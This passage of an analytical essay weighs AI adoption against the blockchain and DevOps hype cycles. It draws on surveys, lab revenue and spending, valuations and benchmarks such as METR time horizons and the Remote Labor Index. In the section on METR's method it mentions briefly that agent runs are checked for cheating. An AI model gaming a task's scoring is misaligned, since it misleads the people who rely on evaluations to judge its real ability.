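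A team can compute all five measures from its own records and see whether it is doing better than last year. Blockchain's promoters never offered buyers anything so easy to check. But a team can score well on the measures while releasing software that nobody wants.

### How far DevOps got

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in the summer of 2025. Only 3.6% said they released less than once every six months, roughly the pace Kim remembers as normal. About 76% released at least once a month, 45% at least once a week and 23% at least once a day. A finished change reached customers within a week for 56% of respondents.

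These are survey answers, and people who fill in a long questionnaire about software delivery probably care about it more than most. Kim's account of earlier practice is also a recollection, and he is a promoter of DevOps. Still, the shift from yearly releases to monthly or weekly ones is too large to be explained by the respondents' enthusiasm. It also falls well short of the boldest examples. Kim recalls that Amazon made 136,000 deployments a day in 2015, a figure that inspired DORA's researchers for years, but only 16.2% of respondents in 2025 released several times a day.

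Not everyone got the benefits. DORA sorted respondents into seven types of team. Two types, each with 20% of respondents, combined quick delivery with few failures, which DORA takes as proof that teams can gain speed without losing stability. Three other types, with 38% of respondents in total, were struggling with unstable systems, inefficient processes or nearly everything. The survey doesn't show how much DevOps caused either outcome, since a company with good engineers and patient management might have done well under any method.

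DORA's latest work is mostly about AI. Its 2025 report links AI use to faster but less stable delivery. A year earlier, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*, AI use had been linked to slower delivery as well as more instability. A June 2026 DORA report on the return on AI spending describes a "J-curve", according to the Japanese technology site @IT (2026). Productivity falls for a time after a company adopts AI, because staff are still learning, have more code to check, and produce it faster than it can be tested and approved. The J-curve differs from Gartner's trough, which is a fall in expectations rather than productivity.

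### Forecasts of failure

Gartner made one plainly optimistic forecast about DevOps. In March 2015, it predicted that 25% of the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest companies, would employ DevOps by 2016 (Gartner, 2015). That share is 500 companies, but the count depends on what "employ" means, since a bank with 300 software teams might or might not qualify if only one had tried DevOps. Gartner also put sales of DevOps tools at $2.3 billion for 2015, up from $1.9 billion, while insisting that DevOps was a philosophy and not really a market.

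Gartner's other forecasts were gloomy. In April 2015, it estimated that by 2018, 90% of the IT operations departments that attempted DevOps without specifically addressing their culture would fail (Gartner, 2015). This forecast is almost impossible to refute, because an analyst can always find something that managers neglected in a failed department's culture and assume that any successful department addressed its own. Perforce (2026), which sells DevOps tools, used similar reasoning when it concluded, after surveying 820 technology professionals, that "DevOps has not failed; incomplete DevOps has."

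*The Secret to DevOps Success* (Costello, 2019) gave Gartner's prediction that through 2022, 75% of DevOps initiatives would fail to meet expectations, mainly because organisations struggle to learn and change. A later version, which *The Top 5 Ways DevOps Fails and How to Prevent Them* calls a working hypothesis, was that 90% would fail to "fully" meet expectations through 2023 unless things changed. Few projects of any kind fully meet expectations. InformationWeek's *Agility in DevOps* presented the 75% forecast as a finding, saying that nearly 75% of initiatives "are failing" and citing Gartner's predictions as the evidence. Lipnickas's 90% may also have started as a forecast.

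Even if the 75% was right and meant real failure, DevOps could still have spread to most companies. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success, a company that tries four times has a 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%, chance of succeeding at least once. (This assumes the attempts are independent. The chance would be higher for a company that learns from its mistakes and lower for one with a hopeless culture.) Once one team succeeds, others can copy it. A technology can therefore succeed despite a high failure rate among projects, as long as failure doesn't stop companies from trying again. The same could be true of AI agents, even if companies cancel many of their projects, as Gartner predicts.

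### How a practice becomes ordinary

When a new programmer at an insurance company saves a change to the shared code in 2026, a program called a pipeline builds the software, runs the tests, and installs the new version if the tests pass. This is DevOps, though nobody tells her so. In 2012, a company that wanted this might have hired a consultant and held a workshop.

Help Net Security's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026) reports a survey by the toolmaker JetBrains in which 83.4% of respondents who use DevOps practices run these pipelines. The figure leaves out people who don't use DevOps, so it isn't an adoption rate. Other findings in the survey suggest more clearly that the pipelines have become ordinary infrastructure. Most developers have no plans to change their pipeline tools, and the ones who might are bothered by rising costs, maintenance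 and complicated settings.

The word "DevOps" is fading faster than the practice. Kim and his colleagues called their research State of DevOps in 2013. DORA's 2025 report has AI in its title instead, though it still uses the old measures. Gartner partly expected this in 2015, when it called DevOps a "likely temporal" market, presumably meaning temporary. The label no longer helps sell a tool if every tool for releasing software does what a DevOps tool does.

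This matters for the argument from past hype because of how people remember hyped technologies. Someone who heard about DevOps at every conference in 2015 and hears little about it now can easily mistake it for a fad. People hear less about blockchain now too, and it's easy to miss that the reason is different. People tend to forget successes when listing overhyped technologies because they stop thinking of them as technologies, while they still joke about the failures. A list drawn up from memory will therefore contain too many failures.

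### Scoring the forecasts

A forecast is untestable here if two honest people with the same facts could disagree about whether it came true.

| Who and when | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2015 | Blockchains hold 10% of world GDP by 2025 (57.9% of respondents) | Missed |
| World Economic Forum, 2015 | The same by 2027 (average answer) | Not yet due, almost certain to miss |
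| World Economic Forum, 2016 | The same by 2020 | Missed |
| World Economic Forum, 2015 | A government collects tax through a blockchain by 2023 (average answer) | Untestable |
| Gartner, June 2019 | Blockchain adds $176 billion of business value by 2025 | Untestable |
| Gartner, October 2019 | Blockchain generates half of $3.1 trillion by 2025 | Untestable |
| Gartner, undated | Blockchain supports $2 trillion of goods and services a year by 2023 | Untestable |
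| Gartner, June 2019 | 90% of companies' blockchain platforms need replacing, by 2021 | Untestable |
| Gartner, March 2015 | A quarter of the Global 2000 employ DevOps by 2016 | Untestable |
| Gartner, April 2015 | 90% of DevOps attempts that ignore culture fail by 2018 | Untestable |
| Costello, 2019 | 75% of DevOps initiatives fall short of expectations through 2022 | Untestable |

No forecast was scored "met", even for the technology that succeeded. Only the forecast about 10% of GDP is clear enough to score, because the council stated a starting value, which showed how it was counting. The table's only real evidence on whether technology forecasts run too early is that one group of enthusiasts was far too early about blockchain, a result repeated for different dates.

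The table is also a poor sample for estimating a base rate. It covers two cases, both famous, one that faded and one that lasted, and replacing DevOps with NFTs would make it two failures out of two. Nearly all the forecasts are about money, adoption or disappointed managers. None predicted what a system would be able to do in a test by a certain year, as a forecast of a human-level assistant must.

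### Who has to join

The two histories are more useful for explaining why DevOps spread and blockchain mostly didn't. A shared ledger for shipping documents is worth having only if the exporter, the shipping line, the ports, the customs offices and the banks all use it. If ten organisations have to join and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Each also has a reason to wait for the others to decide, which lowers the chance further. In 2019 they would also have had to agree on a platform first, and Lee was telling clients at the time that he expected several to coexist for years.

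With DevOps, one team could start on its own. In April 2015, Gartner advised companies to begin with a small pilot in an area where DevOps would neither probably fail nor be too easy, and then to move on to another group. George Spafford, the Gartner analyst whom Costello interviewed, recommended starting with a "politically friendly" group and warned that launching DevOps everywhere at once carried a huge risk of failure. A failed pilot used up a few months of one team's time, and a successful one produced results that other teams could see.

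The contrast has exceptions. Bitcoin also started small, with a few enthusiasts who needed nobody's permission, and cryptocurrency is the part of blockchain that grew. A DevOps team may still depend on others. Kim says a team needs software that lets it test and release its own part without much coordination, and many companies with old systems don't have that. But both exceptions fit the pattern, since each technology did best where people could adopt it without waiting for others.

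On this point, AI assistants are more like DevOps. The owner of a small firm can start using an AI to chase unpaid invoices immediately, without her customers or bank having to join anything, and can stop at any time if it annoys them. Shared ledgers were held back because they needed others to join, an obstacle that AI assistants mostly don't face. A sceptic who expects AI to follow the same course as blockchain therefore needs a different reason. The obvious one is that the assistant might do the job badly, but the histories of blockchain and DevOps are of little help in judging that.

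## AI's use, revenue and spending compared

Customers can stop paying for an assistant that does its job badly, so the number of people who use AI, what they pay and whether they spend more the next year are indirect evidence of how well it works. These figures also help compare AI with blockchain, which few companies turned out to need, and with DevOps, which became ordinary practice. They can't show when an assistant could take over a bookkeeper's whole job.

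### People and firms that use AI

In November 2026, OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. The count comes from OpenAI itself, and someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day.

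Recent estimates of the share of businesses that use AI run from 18% to 86%, mainly because researchers asked different people different questions. The US Census Bureau has the soundest survey. Every two weeks it sends a questionnaire to 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million, so each firm answers once every twelve weeks, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share of firms using AI in any business function at 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. Willison averaged the latest six surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. Use also varies a lot by industry. In May 2026, about 40% of information businesses used AI but only 14% of retailers did, according to the Census Bureau's *Large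 Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Comparisons with earlier years need care because the bureau changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. About 12% of the largest firms answered yes to that question in September 2025, and about 30% answered yes to the broader one by February 2026. The new wording probably caused most of that increase. In October 2026 the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI because of an executive order. The national share dipped to 24.2% and then reached 25.0%. The rise from 17.3% to 24.6% came between the two changes, so wording can't explain it.

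Counting firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as an insurance company. Suppose nine shops with two employees each don't use AI, and one insurer with 82 employees does. Only 10% of the firms use AI, but they employ 82% of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The figure is higher still when workers are asked directly. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, perhaps because many use it without their employer counting it as the firm's AI.

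The highest adoption figures come from narrower groups. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for business owners, who are probably keener on new methods than most. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports more than half of businesses paying for an AI product by September. That figure appears to rest on data from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers may not resemble businesses in general.

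So far, businesses have mostly followed through on their plans to use AI. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the share of businesses that expected to use AI with the share that did six months later. In late 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025, over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did.

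### What the customers pay

At the end of 2024, OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $5.5 billion and Anthropic about $0.9 billion, according to the research group Epoch AI. A year later, the combined figure for those two companies and xAI was $30.4 billion. Anthropic reported about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Gupta in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*. Together, that is about $131 billion, more than four times the 2025 total, which included xAI.

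Annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a year. Anthropic bases its figure on 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A customer charged $1 million for usage in those 28 days therefore adds about $13 million to the annualised figure, whether or not they keep buying. Anthropic recorded $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter, equivalent to $68 billion a year. The gap between that and $81 billion is consistent with sales still rising in October. Adding Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue together gives a rougher figure because the companies have historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

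Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. If 47% a quarter continued for a year, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold, about as fast as the labs grew in 2025. OpenAI's investors have more reason to worry, because its annualised revenue was roughly the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and it missed its own projections. It had released updated GPT-6.2 models on November 17, so better models evidently don't raise revenue immediately, though two weeks is a short time for customers to respond.

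Revenue is weaker evidence of usefulness if the seller charges less than the service costs to provide. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Some of that money went into future products, and the published totals don't show whether current customers cover the cost of serving them. Anthropic was much closer to breaking even. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) also reports this swing. Most of Anthropic's net loss of about $104 billion over nine months is an accounting effect. The company had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and these became more valuable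 as the company did.

Business customers' spending is harder to explain as curiosity, because companies that had tried the software and found it useless would have cut back. More than 11,900 business customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, up from about 950 a year before. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) adds that these customers include more than half of the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies. Anthropic also put its net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times what they had spent a year earlier.

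Crypto never had comparable customers. Richter (2026) observes in *Who Needs Bitcoin & Cryptos* that bitcoin grew to a market value of $2.5 trillion without a product, revenue or profits. In *The Crypto Bros Got Everything They Wanted. And It Still Tanked*, econjared, an economist and former White House adviser, acknowledges that people use digital currencies for a small fraction of legal cross-border transfers, but says his technical advisers regarded blockchain as a "clunky, slow, expensive database".

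### Nine hundred billion dollars of promises

Anthropic has committed to spending $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing capacity and supporting infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Most of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Under some of the contracts, Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity.

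Anthropic could just about meet the first year's bill from its current sales if it had few other costs. After that, its commitments through 2030 average about $117 billion a year, well above the $81 billion it now takes in. It has therefore bet that its revenue will keep growing substantially.

Spending on this scale is better evidence that a company believes its own forecasts than a chief executive's speech, since the company will be in serious trouble if it is wrong. Long Blockchain risked much less by changing its name. But sincere people can be wrong, and some of the money comes from the AI companies' own suppliers. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), Nvidia, AMD, Google and other suppliers of chips or computing bought shares in Anthropic in a $26 billion private sale. A supplier that funds its own customer gets some of its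 money back as orders, which makes demand look more independent than it is.

### From pilot to ordinary use

In October 2026, Gartner reported that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents and that more than 60% expected to do so within two years. It also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner's announcement doesn't give the sample or method behind the 17%. The 40% is a forecast, but people may soon repeat it as a finding, as they did with Gartner's forecast that 75% of DevOps initiatives would disappoint.

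Even if the forecast is right, agents could spread widely, as DevOps did, provided that companies try again after a failure. That depends partly on why they cancelled. A firm that cancelled because an agent cost too much may try again when prices fall. If the agent kept paying the wrong supplier, the firm has evidence that it could not do the work reliably.

Other surveys suggest that many companies have moved beyond trials but still make limited use of AI. Only 18% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs group said they had fully integrated it into their core operations. But 42% used it for financial analysis and business planning, up from 18% in 2024, while its use for marketing copy declined. The software vendor Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue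 said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

### Hours saved and profits unchanged

Workers who use AI mostly say it saves them time. In a Census Bureau survey described by Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026), 31% of those who had used it in the previous week estimated it saved them one to two hours. Another 15% said three to four hours, and 15% said more. About 10% said it saved no time, and 3% said they needed extra time.

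*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

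Both groups could be right. Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, so if 40% of a firm's workers save that much, the firm gains about 2% of its working hours, or less if some of them don't spend the saved time working. A manager could easily miss a gain of that size over three years. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, a modest forecast that doesn't suggest they were carried away by hype. They answered before most of the labs' growth in 2026, so their reports may already be out of date.

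Neither survey is an experiment. In an experiment, researchers would randomly choose which invoices a bookkeeper processes with AI, then compare the times with and without it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a trial of this kind in July 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown can't be used to judge their effect in 2026, but the programmers' mistake is a good reason to distrust workers' estimates of the hours they save.

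Comparisons between firms have a different weakness. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found that 68% of small businesses that used AI frequently had growing revenue in 2025, compared with 37% of those that used it rarely or never. But as PYMNTS acknowledges, growth may lead to AI use rather than the other way round, because a growing business has more money for software and more work to get through.

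### The missing office jobs

If AI were replacing office workers, employment figures should eventually reflect it. In November 2026, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) described a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

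The 1.5 million figure is the gap between actual employment and a line extended from earlier years, so it depends on that line. Anything else that slowed office hiring after the pandemic, such as higher interest rates or overhiring in 2021, would also widen the gap. The decline was already under way in late 2023, when only about 3–5% of firms in each size group told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. That narrow question missed some AI use, but AI can hardly have caused much of the decline up to then. It may well have caused more of the later decline.

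AI may be reducing hiring even where surveys find few layoffs. In the Goldman Sachs group, 84% of owners who used AI said it had not changed their workforce. An owner who bought software instead of hiring a second bookkeeper could honestly give that answer. PYMNTS found that small firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid somebody off.

The table below compares AI with the two earlier technologies. A blank cell means there is no reliable figure, not that the figure is zero.

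| Measure | Blockchain | DevOps | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular use | | 76% of software professionals surveyed release at least monthly (DORA, 2025) | Nearly 1.2 billion ChatGPT users a week, from the company's figures (PYMNTS) |
| Paying customers | | | About 100 million for ChatGPT; over 11,900 businesses paying Anthropic $100,000 or more a year |
| Sales | | $2.3 billion of tools in 2015 (Gartner's estimate) | About $131 billion a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, late 2026 |
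| Past the pilot stage | | | 17% of organisations have deployed agents (Gartner) |
| Effect on work | | 40% of respondents are in teams that are both fast and stable (DORA, 2025), though DevOps may not be the reason | Nine in ten executives report none on jobs or productivity over three years (Yotzov and colleagues) |

AI has already far surpassed the commercial success of either earlier technology, measured by money and users. The case for AI is weaker on its effect on output, which gives sceptics a better argument than the comparison with blockchain does.

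### Crashes and working technologies

A share price depends on the profits that buyers expect, so it can collapse while the product keeps improving. In an extreme example, shares in the memory chip maker Micron fell 98% in the dot-com crash, according to Richter, and stayed below their 2000 high for 24 years. Over those years, memory chips went into billions of phones and computers, and the internet became part of daily life. Someone who bought Micron in 2000 because computers would need far more memory was right about the technology but still lost nearly all of their investment in the crash.

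Anthropic's valuation has changed substantially without any corresponding change in its software. In the autumn of 2026, some investors cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after it disclosed some of its finances. In November its shares began trading at a valuation of about $2 trillion, around 25 times its annualised revenue. That could be far too high even if Claude, its AI model, does everything the company says it does. For example, competitors might force prices down, leaving most of the benefit with customers.

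On December 4, Bloomberg compared the technology boom with crypto, whose latest slump had just taken bitcoin down about 20% in a few days. Mint, which summarised the analysis, sees a similar risk in both markets because buyers pay for expected growth that may not come. It also notes that the large technology companies have revenue and customers, which many cryptocurrencies lack. Bitcoin fell partly because investors worried that advances in AI and quantum computing might eventually break the cryptography that protects it.

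It is hard to tell from prices alone whether AI shares are in a bubble. Das (2026), in *Déjà Vu All Over Again! Are Stock Markets Repeating Dot.com Mistakes?*, wrote in July that AI valuations far exceeded those of the dot-com era. By December, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies weighted towards technology, stood at about 18 times estimated earnings, close to its lowest valuation since 2020. But those earnings are forecasts, and if companies earn half of what analysts expect, buyers at that price will have paid about 36 times earnings.

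A crash could still delay human-level assistants, because the labs pay for computing with investors' money as well as sales revenue. In Richter's account, crypto lost over $2 trillion between October 2025 and June 2026 with little effect outside crypto. But AI companies have borrowed heavily and signed contracts that run for decades, so a crash could force them to build less and train smaller models. Anthropic has some protection, since its listing and the private sale raised over $107 billion, more than its commitments for the next twelve months.

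### How quickly a technology can spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case that AI will spread slowly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to major technologies such as electricity or the internet. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and from the slower work of getting people and organisations to change. They compare AI to the electrification of factories. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric one, and the large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's full economic effects to take decades too, however quickly test scores rise.

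Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an August 2026 post by a well-known roboticist, puts rough numbers on a similar idea:

- A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- Hype can take a technology from obscurity to the daily business press very quickly.
- Software typically needs twenty years or more to go from a well-engineered product to mass use, and hardware needs longer.
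- Reshaping the economy takes over fifty years of continuous large-scale use.

Brooks thinks people make bad predictions because they jump from one scale to another. He saw a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's robotaxis in 2012, yet in 2026 Waymo's licensed fleet in San Francisco was only about 4,000 vehicles. For software, he cites Linux, which began in 1991 but was not adopted by Microsoft until 2012.

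ChatGPT does not fit the twenty-year figure well. It reached over a billion weekly users within four years, and businesses' spending on AI has grown several-fold a year. If adoption continues at the past year's pace, half of US firms would be using AI by about the end of 2029, seven years after ChatGPT appeared. When a reader of the post suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that everyone in his examples had made the same "this time is different" mistake. His warning about wishful thinking is fair, but it doesn't address the figures.

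The evidence that AI is spreading slowly is stronger when it concerns how deeply firms use it. Executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week have not reorganized their firms around it. How fast it spreads depends largely on whether they will have to. To use a task assistant, a firm must decide which jobs to hand over, check the results and change its routines, which takes years. A remote-worker assistant might require much less of this, because it would read the same emails and use the same accounting program as the bookkeeper it replaced. If so, its spread could resemble hiring more than electrification, for which firms had to rebuild their factories. Banks and auditors would still have to accept its work.

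Brooks's third and fourth scales concern deployment, as does most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, so they are compatible with a lab building a remote-worker assistant in 2028 that most offices don't use until the 2040s. But Brooks's first scale bears on capability. If such an assistant depends on a research idea nobody has had yet, ten to twenty years is a reasonable guess. If it needs only improvements to present models, Brooks's account allows for much faster progress, since he describes a "gold rush phase" after a laboratory success in which major refinements arrive about every six months.

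## What assistants can do in tests

If refining present models is enough to produce an assistant that can do a remote worker's job, scores on tests of real work should keep rising towards human levels; if it isn't, they should level off below them. Tests can't settle the question, because scores can rise for years and then stop, but they are the most direct evidence about capability.

### Conversation and general questions

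Language models passed the Turing test, the best-known test of conversation, in 2025. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had each judge exchange messages with a person and a program for five minutes and then say which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to play a character, 73% of the time. The test covers only part of what a conversational assistant does. For example, it doesn't measure whether a program would remember a month later that a user's daughter is allergic to peanuts.

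GAIA, which researchers from Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT published in 2023, tests general assistants on 466 questions. Each question has one short factual answer, but finding it can take a web search, a calculation and a look inside a spreadsheet. People got 92% right, while GPT-4 with plug-ins got 15%. By 2025 the best agents got about three quarters right, and today's models do much better, so GAIA probably can't measure much further progress. The researchers withheld the answers to 300 of the questions but published the other 166, which models may have seen in training.

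### Errands on a computer

OSWorld is closer to the job of moving a dental appointment. It gives an agent a virtual computer to operate by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A program then checks whether the final files and settings are correct. When researchers released the first version in 2024, people completed about 72% of its 369 tasks and the best model completed 12%.

On a later version, OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes per task. Astra's score can't be used to judge whether it matches people, because the human score is from the first version of the test. If the new score includes credit for partly finished tasks, Astra finishes fewer than 72.6% of them. A user can expect to redo at least two or three of every ten such tasks.

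People expect far better from a human assistant, and small error rates add up. If an assistant has a 95% chance of getting each errand right, and its errors are independent, it has only a 36% chance of completing 20 errands without a mistake (0.95²⁰).

### How METR measures a time horizon

OSWorld's headline score doesn't show whether a model fails on long tasks or short ones. METR sorts tasks by how long they take people. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

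*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. An agent then attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and human reviewers check runs that look like cheating. METR then fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

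The curve has two parameters, *h* and β. If *t* is the time people need for a task, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). At *t* = *h* this equals one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for 80% gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is the formula in a technical note by METR (2026).

With β = 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, but in practice the gap can be much wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. With β = 1, the 80% horizon would have been 72 minutes, so β was lower, at about 0.6. The same curve would put the model's 90% horizon at roughly seven minutes.

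The curve is this shallow because length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such a model reaches an 80% success rate only at lengths where few tasks contain whatever makes it fail. This also limits how much retrying helps. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, three attempts would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time, but retrying doesn't help with the third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

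Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a measure based on 50% success doesn't capture reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. He is right that nobody should leave an assistant with a 50% success rate unsupervised. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to have grown at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, which is reasonable but still a guess.

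A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person two hours may take an agent half an hour.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best model's 50% horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

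The two endpoints give a somewhat slower pace. Going from one hour to 27 is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or 4.2 months per doubling. A steady 3.6 months per doubling would have produced 47 hours. Either the pace increased during the period or the two figures, which come from different sets of tasks, aren't fully comparable.

The longest task lengths are the least certain. In January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the lengths of the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the resulting range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which is the reason for the new tasks. Still, if the pace is right, a factor-of-two error in the 27 hours would shift the date at which models reached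 any given length by only 3.6 months.

It is harder to say whether the pace will last. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. It also saw no sign of the levelling-off expected in an S-curve. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so a good fit so far doesn't rule out a later slowdown.

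Growth may slow because labs can't repeat a change that seems to have sped it up. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, puts growth before 2024 at only about threefold a year and links the later acceleration to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. A lab that raises this kind of training from 1% of its computing to 50% gets a one-time fiftyfold increase without buying more chips. The analysis therefore projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

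The pace could also increase if AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a report by four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check their conclusion. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the pace depends on budgets that can't keep growing as they have.

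### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing AI as a remote worker. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale Labs built it from paid client work. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the test uses 240 projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, in 23 fields, which took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. A project counts as a success only if the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

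When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of its projects. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An earlier figure of 16.1% covered only the 218 projects evaluated before US export controls interrupted the work. Stronger models have come out since, so the best agent today could probably complete more.

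Part of the increase came from a better set-up. A second agent now reviews the first one's work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision, which the Center found especially useful. The Center also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, against $50 for the other new models. An employer could use the same set-up, so I would be wrong to discount the gain entirely. Even the $150 limit is low compared with the value of the 240 projects, which were worth about $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average.

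Fable 5 failed a project that asked for a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Its ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model alongside an attractive image-generator picture of a bathroom. An automated judge missed flaws like these. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%.

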